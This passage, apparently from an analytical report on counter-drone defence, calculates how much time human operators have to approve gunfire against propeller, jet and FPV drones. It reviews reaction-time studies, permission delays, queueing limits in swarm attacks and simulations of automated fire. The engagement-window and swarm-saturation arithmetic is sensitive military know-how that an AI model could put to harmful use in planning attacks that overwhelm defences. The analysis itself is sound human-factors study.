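Both formulas assume that each step starts only after the previous one ends. If the machine can do all its work while the operator is thinking, she gains up to m seconds. Three extra seconds add little to the 89 available against the propeller drone, but one extra second against the FPV drone seen late raises the maximum from 0.9 to 1.9 seconds. Gaining that second requires pointing the turret at the object before anyone has identified it, which a crew's safety rules may not allow.

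Using a single flight time is a cautious simplification, because rounds that take half a second to cover 300 metres need only about a twentieth of a second to cover 30. Allowing for this raises the maximum in the last case from 0.9 seconds to about 1.4. A crew that ignored the difference might conclude too soon that nobody could decide in time.

Constant speed is a riskier assumption. Suppose the jet accelerates to 278 metres per second, the dive speed reported for the K5-K, just as it comes within effective range. The free decision time is still 18 seconds because the drone flew the first 3,500 metres at its old speed. The maximum drops from 25 seconds to 21, and the middle zone shrinks from nearly seven seconds to less than three, which gives the gun time for only one burst.

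A drone that weaves takes longer to arrive, which gives the operator more time, but it is also harder to hit. The aiming error grows with the square of the round's flight time. If the drone starts to turn with an acceleration of ten metres per second squared just as the gun fires, it will be 1.25 metres from the predicted point after half a second and 20 metres away after two seconds. Weaving therefore reduces the gun's effective range and leaves fewer useful shots, despite the extra time.

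The formulas also assume the gun is beside whatever it protects. If it is elsewhere, the crew has to measure effective range from the gun and the keep-out distance from the drone's target, then work out when the drone will cross each boundary. The drone may fly out of the gun's range before reaching its target, so the last chance to fire can come before the drone reaches the keep-out distance.

Rules of engagement can change the result as much as the equipment does. Bullard and colleagues give the example of a base that forbids its defenders to fire until a drone is within one nautical mile (1,852 metres), or much closer. If the limit lies inside the gun's effective range, it replaces effective range in the first formula. With a limit of 800 metres, the operator facing the propeller drone has 79 seconds of free decision time instead of 65, but the gun can fire at most two bursts instead of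 five, which leaves fewer chances to correct a miss.

### What the Naval Postgraduate School models found

Tan and colleagues use the example of an imaginary airport threatened by hobby drones flying at up to 68 km/h, or 19 metres per second. The defenders mainly use jammers rather than guns. Tan and colleagues rate the defence by multiplying the chances that each step succeeds. The defence has a 67.5 per cent chance of sensing the drone, tracking it and passing on the data, and a 63.9 per cent chance of then stopping it safely, so it works about 43 per cent of the time. Better sensors and a mix of jammers and physical weapons raise the figure to 77 per cent.

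Tan and colleagues account for time in a separate simulation rather than in that multiplication. They varied the inputs, and detection range and response time had the most effect. When processing, response or neutralisation took longer than ten seconds, the chance of stopping the drone fell steeply.

The ten-second figure depends on the speeds and distances in the simulation, and Tan and colleagues say their data are deliberately fictitious. In the propeller-drone case above, a ten-second processing step would make no difference, but the FPV drone seen late would hit its target long before the step ended. The broader finding, that range and delay matter most, is more useful because it also follows from the two formulas.

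Tan and colleagues suggest using the time needed for identification to judge whether to keep a person in the loop or fully automate the process. But time alone can't settle this, as their own remedies show. They recommend AI assistance to shorten processing and a human in the loop to reduce the risk of firing at the wrong object. They expect both measures to help, but their ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement, so the ratings don't show how many seconds a person would add or how many mistakes she would prevent.

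Bullard and colleagues try to save time between detection and firing. Their software would use sensor data already combined by a separate program to assess whether an object is a threat and recommend a weapon. The operator would then check the rules and the danger to bystanders before approving. For example, the software would suggest a missile against a drone at least half a mile away that is closing at over 100 miles per hour, if the missile is ready and the risk to bystanders is acceptable.

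They conclude that such a tool would let a single operator respond faster, but their simulation tested only whether the logic sorted objects correctly, for instance by ruling out friendly aircraft and recommending an attack on a drone that came too close. The simulated drones flew at 3 to 15 metres per second, slower than any of the four cases above. The study's planned scenarios include an attack at 250 knots, or about 129 metres per second, but they give the detection distance only as "X" nautical miles, so readers cannot calculate a time budget.

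The simulation classifies an object by comparing its positions over two time steps. If the object isn't flying straight, the simulation treats it as a bird and discards it. This takes very little time, but it would also discard an attack drone that weaved.

The simulation included no human operator, so it couldn't measure how long people take to approve a shot or how much time the software would save them. Bullard and colleagues still recommend that a later version fire without human approval, and they expect future simulations to confirm that human decisions take too long.

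## Step three: how long a person takes to decide

The time an operator needs to decide is the least documented part of the budget. The formulas for free and maximum decision time give only the time available to her. No published trial appears to have timed counter-drone operators from the alert to the approval of a shot, so estimates have to come from older air-defence tests and from laboratory tasks that resemble parts of the job.

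### What the operator does in those seconds

An operator has to notice the alert and look at the right display. She then judges whether the object is a hostile drone, checks that the rules allow a shot and that the line of fire is clear, asks for permission if she needs it, and presses the control.

How quickly she finds the object depends on whether the system gives her an alert or a cue. *FM 44-46*, a US Army manual for teams with shoulder-fired missiles, distinguishes an alert, which only warns of danger, from a cue, which gives the object's position in three dimensions and a tentative identification. After an alert she still has to search the sky or the screen, whereas a cue can show her where to look.

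The rules for firing determine what the operator has to establish first. *The Effect of Target Background and Aspect Angle on Performance* (Johnson, Barber and Lockhart, 1988) describes three settings that American air defenders used. Under Weapons Hold, a team fires only in self-defence. Under Weapons Tight, it fires only at aircraft it has positively identified as hostile. Under Weapons Free, it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. A team that can see only a grey dot must keep looking under Weapons Tight, but may already be allowed to fire under Weapons Free. A decision time measured under one setting therefore doesn't apply to another.

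Checking the line of fire is separate from deciding whether a drone is hostile, since a clearly hostile drone can still have a block of flats behind it. None of the experiments described below timed this check.

### Reacting, choosing and identifying

Someone waiting for a light to come on, with a finger already on a button, takes roughly a quarter of a second to press the button once the light appears. This delay is called *simple reaction time*, and it involves no choice.

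Choosing between several responses takes longer. In the early 1950s, the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman found that reaction time rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of equally likely alternatives doubles. This is now known as the Hick-Hyman law:

reaction time = a + b × log₂(n)

Here n is the number of alternatives, a is the time needed to see the signal and move the finger, and b is the extra time for each doubling of n. If we assume, for example, that a is 0.2 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds, choosing among eight buttons takes 0.2 + 0.15 × 3 = 0.65 seconds.

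The law applies when the signal is clear and the person knows which button goes with it. An operator looking at a poor image doesn't yet know what the signal is. She may have to zoom in, watch how the object moves and compare the picture with the radar track. The claim that people react in half a second may be true of pressing the button, but it is a poor guide to how long they need to tell a drone from a bird.

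People can make some judgements quickly when the image is clear. *Examining cognition in action* describes a drill in which participants saw life-size images of people for one second each. They had to fire at anyone pointing a weapon at them and hold fire if the person was unarmed. A visible weapon lets a person decide almost at once, but an operator looking at a quadcopter a few pixels wide has no comparable cue.

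### Times from air-defence tests

The closest field evidence comes from soldiers who had to identify aircraft by eye. Johnson and colleagues tested 12 two-man teams with Stinger missiles in the New Mexico desert, using flying models of American and Soviet jets at one seventh of full size. They converted the distances and speeds to full scale, giving a jet speed of about 600 knots (309 metres per second). Each team faced eight jets under Weapons Tight, had about 30 seconds' warning, and used binoculars to identify the jets.

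Against the sky, the teams detected the jets at an average of 8.1 kilometres and identified them at 3.4. Against mountains, they detected them at 3.5 kilometres and identified them at 2.3. Dividing the distance between the two points by the jets' speed gives about 15 seconds from detection to identification against the sky and about four against the mountains. These times are rough because the jets did not fly straight at the team.

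Teams probably took longer against the sky, the easier background, because they saw the jet as a distant dot and then had to wait until it was close enough to recognise. Against the mountains, the jet was already fairly close when they noticed it. Most of the 15 seconds was therefore probably spent waiting rather than judging. A time budget that starts at decision range already leaves out that wait, so the four seconds are the better guide to how long the judgement takes.

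Even with a warning, many teams fired late. They fired at 20 of the hostile jets that appeared against the mountains, but 15 of those shots came after the jet had turned and was flying away. Johnson and colleagues conclude that having to identify aircraft by eye seriously limits a team's ability to engage them at the missile's full range.

The Army also set target times for crews facing hovering helicopters. *Short Range Air Defense (SHORAD) Engagement Performance Criteria Development and Validation* (Barber, 1990) lists provisional limits, which Barber then checked in field tests with about a hundred crews. A crew had to identify the helicopter within 5 seconds of detecting it in an easy scenario, 7 in a medium one and 9 in a hard one. The limits from detection to firing were 8, 12 and 15 seconds. These figures show what the Army considered good enough, not how long crews actually took.

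Both sets of figures have limited value for drones. A helicopter is much larger than a quadcopter, and soldiers had learned its outline in training. Barber's crews also worked in clear daylight and knew the target's direction to within 15 degrees. The tests can't show how long a tired operator needs to identify a small drone on a thermal camera at night.

### Times from the laboratory

In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) used a simulated radar screen. Participants clicked on a moving dot, read details such as its speed, altitude and response to an identification signal, and followed a printed decision tree to label it hostile or non-hostile. In preliminary runs, people took an average of 9 to 15 seconds per object. In the first main experiment, 28 adults recruited through public advertisements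 worked through 24 two-minute rounds, and Kaza and colleagues used the results from 18 of the adults.

A trained operator following a familiar procedure would probably be faster. But the tree told participants which facts to check and in what order, while a real operator may have contradictory sensor readings and no rule that covers them. The task also had no camera picture, so it tested reading and rule-following rather than recognition.

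An operator has less to do when the software has already suggested an answer. In driving experiments, *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) measured how long drivers took to accept or reject an automated vehicle's suggestion by pressing a key. They needed no more than 3.5 seconds on average. This is encouraging for turrets that propose a target and wait for a yes or no, but drivers are more familiar with road scenes than operators are with thermal images of distant drones. A quick yes may also mean that the person trusted the machine without checking.

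In other experiments, researchers set the time limit in advance. Another driving experiment in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* gave drivers 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to accept or reject the suggestion. In *Research on the Applicability of Touchscreens in Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Missions*, 30 students had between two and four seconds, depending on the difficulty, to respond to alarms and identify radar targets. Such limits are useful for studying mistakes or comparing controls, but they don't measure how long a person takes to decide.

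### What a faster answer costs

An operator can nearly always answer sooner if she accepts more mistakes. Suppose one look at a poor picture gives her the right answer 70 per cent of the time. If she takes three looks and goes with the majority, she is right 78 per cent of the time, and with five looks, 84 per cent. The fourth and fifth looks improve her accuracy less than the second and third did. If each look takes a second, an FPV drone flying at 30 metres per second comes 60 metres closer during those last two.

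This calculation assumes that the looks are independent. If the picture hasn't changed, she may make the same mistake five times. Waiting helps only if the drone gets larger on the screen or does something revealing.

Kaza and colleagues gave participants two minutes to label between 6 and 15 objects, and the computer labelled any that were left more or less at random. Someone who followed the researchers' decision tree correctly would catch 87 per cent of hostile objects and wrongly label 4.6 per cent of harmless ones as hostile. Kaza and colleagues found that a simple model, in which each object takes 12 seconds, roughly matched the results. In this model, a person with 15 objects finishes ten and the other five are labelled at random, so the share of hostile objects caught falls to about 75 per cent and the share of harmless objects labelled hostile rises to about 20 per cent.

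These errors come from unfinished work, so they don't measure how accurate people are when they hurry. But they are a reason to care what the system does when the operator hasn't answered. A gun that fires by default would treat every unfinished case as hostile, including the harmless ones.

The Army's provisional standards also allowed high error rates. Crews needed to identify 70 to 80 per cent of aircraft correctly, depending on the difficulty, and could pass even if they fired on 20 to 30 per cent of friendly aircraft. The five to nine seconds allowed for identification should be read with these error rates in mind.

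A single accuracy figure can hide a trade between missing threats and firing at harmless targets. In the shooting drill, 25 of the 30 images showed an armed person, so a participant who always fired would have been right 83 per cent of the time and wrong about every unarmed person. At a quiet base where nearly every alert is a bird, an operator who dismissed every alert could score even higher but would miss any drone that came. A test therefore has to report missed drones and shots at harmless objects separately.

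### Long, uneventful watches

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed faint signals during long watches. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*, and it is a danger for a counter-drone operator who may see nothing hostile for weeks.

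Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026) write in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* that false alarms add to operators' fatigue and make them less accurate at telling drones from other objects. An operator who has checked 50 alerts in one night that turned out to be birds also has good reason to take longer over the next one.

The available timings largely leave this effect out. Barber kept the workload moderate to prevent fatigue and loss of attention, and warned crews 20 to 60 seconds before each target appeared. The Stinger trials lasted one to three minutes, and Kaza's participants could rest between rounds. All these people knew something was about to happen. If an operator on a real watch notices the alert ten seconds late, she has only three seconds left of the 13 available for the FPV drone seen early, however quickly she judges the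 picture.

### What to time, and which figure to use

A crew can fill the gap by measuring how long its own operators take to decide. Doroftei and colleagues propose three measures for comparing counter-drone interfaces, based partly on their experience of European trials, but they publish no times.

| Measure | Starts | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | The alert appears | The operator acknowledges it |
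| Time to track | The operator selects a track | A camera shows the object |
| Time to verify | The alert appears | The operator has confirmed a threat or ruled one out |

A crew shouldn't add together the times to acknowledge, track and verify, because the time to verify already includes the time to acknowledge and usually the time to track. It also includes the seconds the camera needs to turn, which a budget that starts at decision range should exclude.

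After verification, the operator still has to check the rules and the line of fire, get any permission she needs and press the control. The most useful figure for a time budget is therefore a fourth one, the time from a usable picture to the approved shot.

Doroftei and colleagues write that operators may have only a few tens of seconds to detect, classify, escalate and respond. This figure estimates the time available to them, so it shouldn't go into the budget as the time they need.

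The crew then has to choose one number from many timings, and the average is a poor choice. Most decisions are usually fast, but some, often the ambiguous ones, take much longer. Suppose a crew averages six seconds, but 95 per cent of its decisions take up to 12 seconds. Against the FPV drone seen early, a six-second decision leaves time for three bursts and a 12-second decision for only one. If the crew had at most eight seconds to decide, its average would look safe, but many of its decisions would come too late.

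A cautious budget allows enough time for 95 per cent of decisions, though a crew guarding something especially valuable might prefer 99 per cent. This figure should come from timing the whole sequence rather than adding the equivalent figures for each step, because an operator is unlikely to be slow at every step on the same occasion.

Measuring how long the slowest decisions take requires more trials than measuring the average. If a crew times 20 decisions, there is a 36 per cent chance (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times) that none of them falls in the slowest 5 per cent. The crew needs to time 59 decisions to reduce that chance below 5 per cent. It also has to keep failures in the record. Kaza and colleagues discarded participants who finished less than 55 per cent of their tasks. That may be reasonable for comparing ways to divide work, but in a time budget it would remove the people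 who were too slow. Some of the trials should be unannounced and late in a shift.

### The four cases again

A crew can use the published times as a rough check until it has its own. In the next table, "in time" means the person decides within the free decision time, and "fewer bursts" means the person decides after it but before the maximum.

| Task | Seconds | Propeller drone | Jet drone | FPV drone seen early | FPV drone seen late |
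|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject a suggestion while driving (*Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*) | Up to 3.5 on average | In time | In time | In time | Too late |
| Identify a jet seen against mountains (calculated from Johnson and colleagues) | About 4 | In time | In time | In time | Too late |
| Identify a helicopter (Barber's pass marks) | 5–9 | In time | In time | Fewer bursts above 5 s | Too late |
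| Classify a radar track by fixed rules (Kaza and colleagues) | 9–15 on average | In time | In time | Fewer bursts, too late above 13 s | Too late |

Human decision time is hardly a constraint for the propeller drone. With 65 seconds of free decision time, the operator could do the slowest of these tasks four times. She may need to look again because an early judgement can go out of date. The simulated air-defence task in *Supporting dynamic change detection* required participants to keep rechecking aircraft they had already classified, because an aircraft's threat level could change at any moment.

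Crews have less time to spare against the jet than the table suggests, because most of the figures are averages. If a slow decision takes twice the average time, as in the invented crew above, the 12 seconds in Kaza's model become 24. That is one second under the maximum and leaves time for one burst instead of two.

The assumed decision time matters most for an FPV drone seen early. An operator who only has to confirm a suggestion may lose no shots, while one who has to work through a checklist may lose the target.

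When an FPV drone is seen late, the operator has at most 0.9 seconds to decide, and every task in the table takes much longer. She could press a button in that time, but only if she already knew she wanted to fire. The more generous assumptions about the machine and the rounds' flight time raise the limit to between one and two seconds, which is still too short for any of the tasks.

### Seconds to decide, minutes to get permission

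All these times are for an operator who is allowed to approve the shot herself. If she has to ask someone else, the delay depends on who answers the phone, what that person already knows and whether a third office has to agree. Getting permission to stop the drone may take several minutes, even if she recognises it in five seconds.

Such arrangements are common away from the front. Doroftei and colleagues write that most EU countries allow authorised organisations to detect drones but reserve active measures against them for the military or specialised police. An airport operator may therefore identify a drone but have no right to act against it. A US report on a simulated swarm attack also points to a lack of effective legal authority for countering drones, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Simulated drone swarm attack reveals gaps in C-UAS detection and mitigation*.

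Measurements of how long permission takes are even harder to find than measurements of decision times. *Counter drone tabletop exercises*, a page from the command software vendor TacLink C2, mentions an exercise at Fort Bragg that gave participants three minutes to coordinate a response among several agencies. The organisers kept the limit short to put people under pressure, so the three minutes are an assumption about a fast response rather than a measurement.

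Even three minutes would be too long in all four cases, because the propeller drone flies nine kilometres in that time and the jet flies 27. To wait three minutes and still complete one burst, the larger gun's crew would need a usable picture of the propeller drone at about 9.6 kilometres and of the jet at about 28, compared with the five kilometres assumed for both. If a crew loses a drone this way, the person watching the screen may still have decided in time. Removing her from the decision would save a few seconds, but the three-minute wait would remain unless the commanders also dropped the requirement to ask.

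Software can shorten some of these exchanges. *Integrating Counter-UAS Systems into the UTM System for Reliable Decision Making* (Shoufan and Alkadi, 2021) proposes linking counter-drone systems to the databases used to manage civilian drone traffic. The defenders could then check whether a drone is registered and has permission to fly, and the authority could tell them whether to tolerate it or stop it. In a simulation with one drone, the authority's decision came about 2.5 seconds after detection.

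The simulation behind that figure left out the operator's response time, as Shoufan and Alkadi acknowledge. It ran on a single computer, with scripts standing in for the authority and the drone's pilot. In a real case, a drone might transmit no identity while the database showed an authorised flight in the same area. The authority would then message the pilot of that flight, and would approve immediate action if he replied that he wasn't flying or didn't answer before a time limit. The defenders would have to wait for an innocent person to read the message and reply, or for the time limit to run out.

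## Step four: what changes when several drones arrive at once

So far, each case has had one drone, with the operator and the gun both free to deal with it. When several arrive together, a drone may have to wait while the operator judges another, and wait again while the gun fires at another. With only one gun, the gun often falls behind before the operator does.

### A queue with two stages

When several drones arrive at once, each must pass through two stages: the operator decides whether to fire, and then the gun engages the drone. If the gun takes longer per drone than the operator, approved targets queue for the gun, and adding a second operator would only make that queue longer.

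An operator takes s seconds to make one decision, a gun takes g seconds to complete one engagement, and there are n guns. The examples below assume s is 5 and g is 8. The eight seconds are the larger gun's three seconds of machine time, two of flight time and two for the burst, plus one to see whether the drone is falling.

While the gun engages one drone, the operator can judge the next. She needs five seconds and the gun needs eight, so an approved target is waiting when the gun comes free. The gun can therefore engage three drones in 26 seconds with her there, as long as she approves the first early enough. A crew that adds the two times together gets 13 seconds per drone, and would wrongly conclude that the gun can engage only two in 26 seconds and that removing the operator would make room for a third.

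With several guns, one of them comes free every g ÷ n seconds on average. The operator holds them up only if she takes longer than that:

one operator limits the defence only when s > g ÷ n

A single gun is slower than this operator, but with two guns, one comes free every four seconds, so together they can outpace her. In a long attack, she would approve fire on 12 drones a minute, while the two guns could engage 15.

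This assumes one engagement per approval. If each burst has only an even chance of hitting, and the approval covers further attempts on the same drone, each gun needs about 16 seconds per drone. The operator then delays the guns only if there are at least four of them, so her speed matters less when the guns are less accurate.

The rule also leaves out the start of the attack. If the operator can judge drones well beyond effective range, she can approve several targets before any gun can engage them, so even a slow operator may stay ahead of a short attack. But if fog cuts the decision range against propeller drones to 1,500 metres, the gun has to wait five seconds for its first approval and has time for two engagements instead of three, even though the operator still works faster than the gun.

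### The illustrative cases with several drones

Suppose that all the drones reach decision range at the same moment and that every gun can reach every drone. The crew can then work out two numbers, rounding each division down:

drones the guns can engage = n × (firing window ÷ g)

drones the operator can approve = maximum decision time ÷ s

The firing window is the time a drone takes to fly from effective range to the keep-out distance. The smaller of the two numbers limits the defence.

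Against propeller drones flying at 50 metres per second, the larger gun has a window of 26 seconds, enough for three engagements, and the operator has 89 seconds, enough for 17 decisions. Against jets flying at 150 metres per second, the gun has less than nine seconds, enough for one engagement, and the operator has 25 seconds, enough for five decisions.

| Drones | Guns | Guns can engage | Operator can approve | Limit |
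|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller | 1 | 3 | 17 | Gun |
| Jet | 1 | 1 | 5 | Gun |
| Jet | 6 | 6 | 5 | Operator |
| Propeller | 6 | 18 | 17 | Operator, narrowly |
| FPV seen early | 1 small turret | 3 | 2 | Operator |

If ten propeller drones attack a single gun, the operator can approve all ten targets in 50 seconds, but seven drones still get past. It might be six if the gun is already aimed at the first drone when it comes within range and loses no time afterwards. Removing the operator would not stop any of the seven. A second gun would stop more drones than a faster decision would.

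With six guns and six jets, the operator's decision time does let one jet through. She approves fire on the fifth after 25 seconds, which is the last useful moment, and would need until 30 seconds for the sixth. She could approve all six in 24 seconds if each decision took four seconds instead of five. But if each took 12 seconds, as in the model that Kaza and colleagues used for their radar task, she would approve fire on only two jets, and four guns would go unused.

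Even a single small turret can engage more drones than its operator has time to approve. It works faster, at about three seconds per engagement, so it can engage three FPV drones in the nine-second window it has when they are seen at 500 metres. The operator has 13 seconds, which is enough for only two decisions. As turrets improve, human approval for every drone therefore becomes the slowest step sooner.

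### Gaps, false alarms and groups

Attackers rarely get drones to arrive at exactly the same moment, and small gaps help the defence a great deal. If the six jets arrive one second, or 150 metres, apart, the operator has five more seconds for the last one and can approve all six. A gun needs longer gaps, but one gun can engage every jet in a column if they arrive eight seconds, or 1,200 metres, apart. If propeller drones arrive four seconds apart, the gun falls behind, but it engages five before one gets past, compared with three when they arrive together.

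A second operator doubles the number of decisions if the two divide the tracks between them. If coordination adds a second to every decision, each operator can approve four jets in 25 seconds. Together they can approve eight, which is more than enough for six guns. If the rules require both to agree on each drone, the second operator adds no capacity.

False alarms take up the operator's time but add no targets for the guns. If one bird appears for every real drone and takes just as long to judge, she needs ten seconds per real drone. In a long attack, that makes her slower than even a single gun.

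When guns are scarce, an operator who rejects false targets may increase the number of drones that the defence stops. If three propeller drones and three birds approach a gun that can make only three engagements, the operator can judge all six objects in 30 seconds, well before they come within range, and the gun can then use all three engagements on the drones. A gun that fired at everything would waste, on average, half of its engagements on birds. Software could also reject the birds if it were as accurate as the operator, but then its accuracy, much more than the number of drones, would justify removing the operator.

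One decision can also cover a group. Suppose the operator recognises six jets as a single formation, and spends five seconds on the formation and one second checking each jet. After those 11 seconds, the guns have all their targets, and the jets are not yet within range. The risk is that a mistake about the group applies to every drone in it, so a friendly drone flying home behind the formation could be approved as a target after a one-second check. Software that ranks the targets also saves time, because the operator doesn't have to choose where to look next.

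### How many vehicles one person can manage

The queue treats the operator as a machine that produces an answer every five seconds. Researchers have not run this test with counter-drone crews, but they have long studied how many robots or drones of one's own a single person can supervise, a number they call *fan-out*. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from the usual formula:

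fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

*Neglect time* is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and *interaction time* is how long a person needs to put it right. If each vehicle can go 45 seconds without attention and then needs five seconds of it, one person can manage ten vehicles.

The operator can leave each jet for up to 20 seconds before she must spend five seconds on it, so the same formula gives a limit of 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5 jets. This is an upper limit because it assumes she turns to the next drone the instant she finishes with the last.

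Cummings and Mitchell argue that people cannot do this. A person can solve only one complex problem at a time, so problems that arrive together form a queue. People also fail to notice that a vehicle needs them, and that delay can last from seconds to minutes. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the robots in the example also wait ten seconds each time, one person can manage only four of them, down from ten. When Cummings and Mitchell added waiting times to their predictions for a simulation of several independent drones, the predicted number fell by up to 67 per cent. It still fell by 36 per cent with *management by exception*, which puts the person on the loop.

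These percentages come from people directing their own aircraft, so they cannot predict how a gun crew would perform, but they make a useful stress test. Cutting the operator's capacity by 67 per cent would leave her able to handle five propeller drones instead of 17, or one jet instead of five. A single gun can engage three propeller drones or one jet, so she would still keep up. Against jets, she would become the limit with two guns, rather than with six as in the simple queue.

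### One person and four drones

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives the most detailed evidence on what causes the waiting. In its simulator experiment, 12 people, most of them military officers or cadets, each supervised four highly automated drones attacking air-defence sites. After about two hours of training, they worked through two half-hour missions, one with seven changes of plan and one with 13.

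Mitchell and colleagues assigned three people to each of four levels of automation. The lowest level showed the schedule as a table, and the next showed it as a timeline. The third added recommendations for avoiding busy periods. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, and the participant had up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

Queues accounted for only 5 per cent of all waiting time in the quieter mission and 11 per cent in the busier one. Failure to notice that a drone needed attention accounted for 63 and 72 per cent. People who lost more time this way also scored much worse (a correlation of −0.89).

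This casts doubt on the queue model's assumption that the operator always knows what is waiting. If she took five seconds to notice each new track before she began to judge it, she would approve two jets instead of five in 25 seconds. A counter-drone system can sound an alarm for each track, which should shorten that delay, though the participants also missed things that the simulator had announced to them.

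More automation helped, but not at every level. Operators at the highest level had the least total waiting time. In the busy mission they also scored significantly higher than those who received recommendations, who did worst of all. Mitchell and colleagues think that operators who received recommendations were tempted to rearrange the whole schedule when they should have been dealing with the next few minutes.

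The participants also destroyed eight targets despite new orders to leave them alone, seven of them in the busy mission. These mistakes were more common at the lowest and highest levels of automation than at the two in between. With so few participants and mistakes, the difference was not statistically significant and is too weak to support an argument for or against automatic fire.

### When the workload becomes too much

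In the busy mission, some people could no longer cope, and they reacted in two ways. One participant gave up on a drone, left it circling for more than seven minutes and kept two of the others on plan. Another tried to keep controlling all four and missed deadlines with every one, then did much better after abandoning one of them.

A counter-drone operator who abandons some tracks may be making the best choice available, but what happens to those tracks then depends on whether the gun fires by default.

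Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became much worse once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Queueing arithmetic suggests one reason why trouble starts well short of 100 per cent. When objects arrive at random and each takes s seconds to judge, the average wait before the operator can start on one is:

average wait = u × s ÷ (2 × (1 − u))

u is the share of time the operator is busy. With five-second decisions, the wait is about six seconds at 70 per cent and 22.5 seconds at 90 per cent. Adding the decision itself brings the totals to about 11 and 27.5 seconds. Jets allow 18 seconds before the crew loses a shot and 25 before it is too late. An operator who is busy 70 per cent of the time therefore usually decides early enough, but at 90 per cent her average decision comes too late, even though she has spare time over the attack as a whole.

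The formula assumes that every decision takes equally long. If decision times vary so widely that their standard deviation equals their average, the waits double. Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, found a similar effect in a simulation of one operator supervising several kinds of unmanned vehicle, which he checked against experiments with people. Average waits became markedly longer once the variation in task times exceeded 40 per cent. A mixed attack of quadcopters, jets and decoys could have this effect on a gun crew, because some objects are much harder to judge than others.

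Workload can also rise abruptly as the number of vehicles grows. McGrogan and Schneider (2011), in *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, modelled the tasks of a pilot flying Predators, large American surveillance and attack drones. Based on pilots' comments, they set 60 as the workload score above which performance was likely to suffer over time. With one or two aircraft on a quiet mission, the modelled pilot's score never reached 60. With four, it was above 60 for 21 per cent of the time, and when they added unexpected events it regularly passed 100. Much of the load came from talking to other people, which counting aircraft does not capture. The scores were modelled rather than measured on pilots flying four aircraft.

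Other evidence suggests that the number of machines may matter less than the kind of work they create. IEEE Spectrum reported on a study, connected with the US research agency DARPA, of people commanding robot swarms. The commanders were most often overloaded when they had to devise several new tactics or check which vehicles were available to launch. The researcher Julie Adams concluded that the number of robots may matter less than earlier theories supposed. This fits the arithmetic for a group decision, in which six jets in formation may take little longer than one, but it is less reassuring for an operator who has to examine six unrelated objects.

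A sudden arrival may also make each judgement less accurate. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. People were less accurate after the number jumped by eight than when they saw the same number of drones without a jump, and more accurate after it dropped by eight.

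Hunt and colleagues recruited ordinary people online, and their task of watching for a missing dot is very different from deciding whether to shoot. But if the effect carries over, a crew that goes from an empty screen to a dozen tracks will make more mistakes or need more time per drone, and a value of s measured with single drones will be too low. The crew should time its operators with several tracks appearing at once.

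### Alerts and screens

One drone can put several alerts in the operator's queue. Suppose the radar, the radio receiver and the camera each raise a separate alert for the same jet. If the operator needs one second to recognise and dismiss each of the two duplicates, every jet takes seven seconds of her time instead of five. In 25 seconds she can approve fire on three jets rather than five.

Doroftei and colleagues warn about such cascades, based on trials of counter-drone systems from several manufacturers. They found that systems had to group alerts by track and suppress rapid repeats to keep operators' attention on the most serious threats. They also describe operators watching a map, a radar display, camera video, radio analysis and a list of alerts while talking to other people. When many drones appear, a cluttered display can leave an operator reacting to whatever flashed last. Doroftei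 and colleagues don't name the products tested, so a buyer can't use their findings to check a manufacturer's claim that its interface prevents overload. They recommend testing systems with tens of simultaneous tracks, and a buyer can ask to see such a test.

A good display can draw attention away from another one. In the experiment by Mitchell and colleagues, many of the people given a timeline scheduled everything from it and rarely looked at the map on the next screen. Some flew their drones through areas marked as dangerous. Others tried to fire when the timeline showed it was time, and only then found that the drone was at the wrong target. People with the plain table had to compare the two screens constantly, and they avoided this mistake. An operator in a gun crew could make a similar mistake by working down a list of threats without seeing on the map that one of them is over a town.

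### What the simulations leave out

Two recent simulations of swarm attacks contain no human, so they do not test whether one could keep up. *A Novel Approach to Quantify Counter-Drone System Effectiveness Against UAS Swarms* (Hotters, Kalliatakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in which 200 to 400 drones similar to the Shahed attack a long-range air-defence system protected by five gun units. Hotters and colleagues varied the guns' effective range, the speed at which they turn and the average number of rounds needed to destroy a drone.

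Range and rounds per kill had the most effect. The defence did best when the guns could reach beyond 5.5 kilometres and needed few rounds per kill. Faster turning helped only a little, mainly for the slowest turrets. Limited ammunition probably explains part of this. Each gun carries 640 rounds, so the five guns have 3,200 in total. At 23 rounds per drone, the highest average in the study, they would run out after 139 drones. To destroy 400 without reloading, they would need to average eight rounds or fewer per drone.

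The simulated guns fire without needing approval, so these results cannot show whether an operator would have limited the rate of fire. By the queue model's rough estimate, one person approving 200 drones separately at five seconds each would need almost 17 minutes, during which a drone at 50 metres per second would fly 50 kilometres. If each of the five guns had its own operator and a fifth of the drones, the approvals would take 200 seconds, or ten kilometres of flight. That might be feasible with good sensors and a clear division of the sky, but there would still be too little ammunition.

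*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) simulates a much smaller space. Fifty drones start about 100 metres in front of four weapons, and software chooses a target for each weapon every tenth of a second. The software learned by trial and error in the simulation and allowed less damage on average than a set of hand-written rules did. Palmas mentions that a human operator might receive the software's ranking but does not specify a reaction time for that person.

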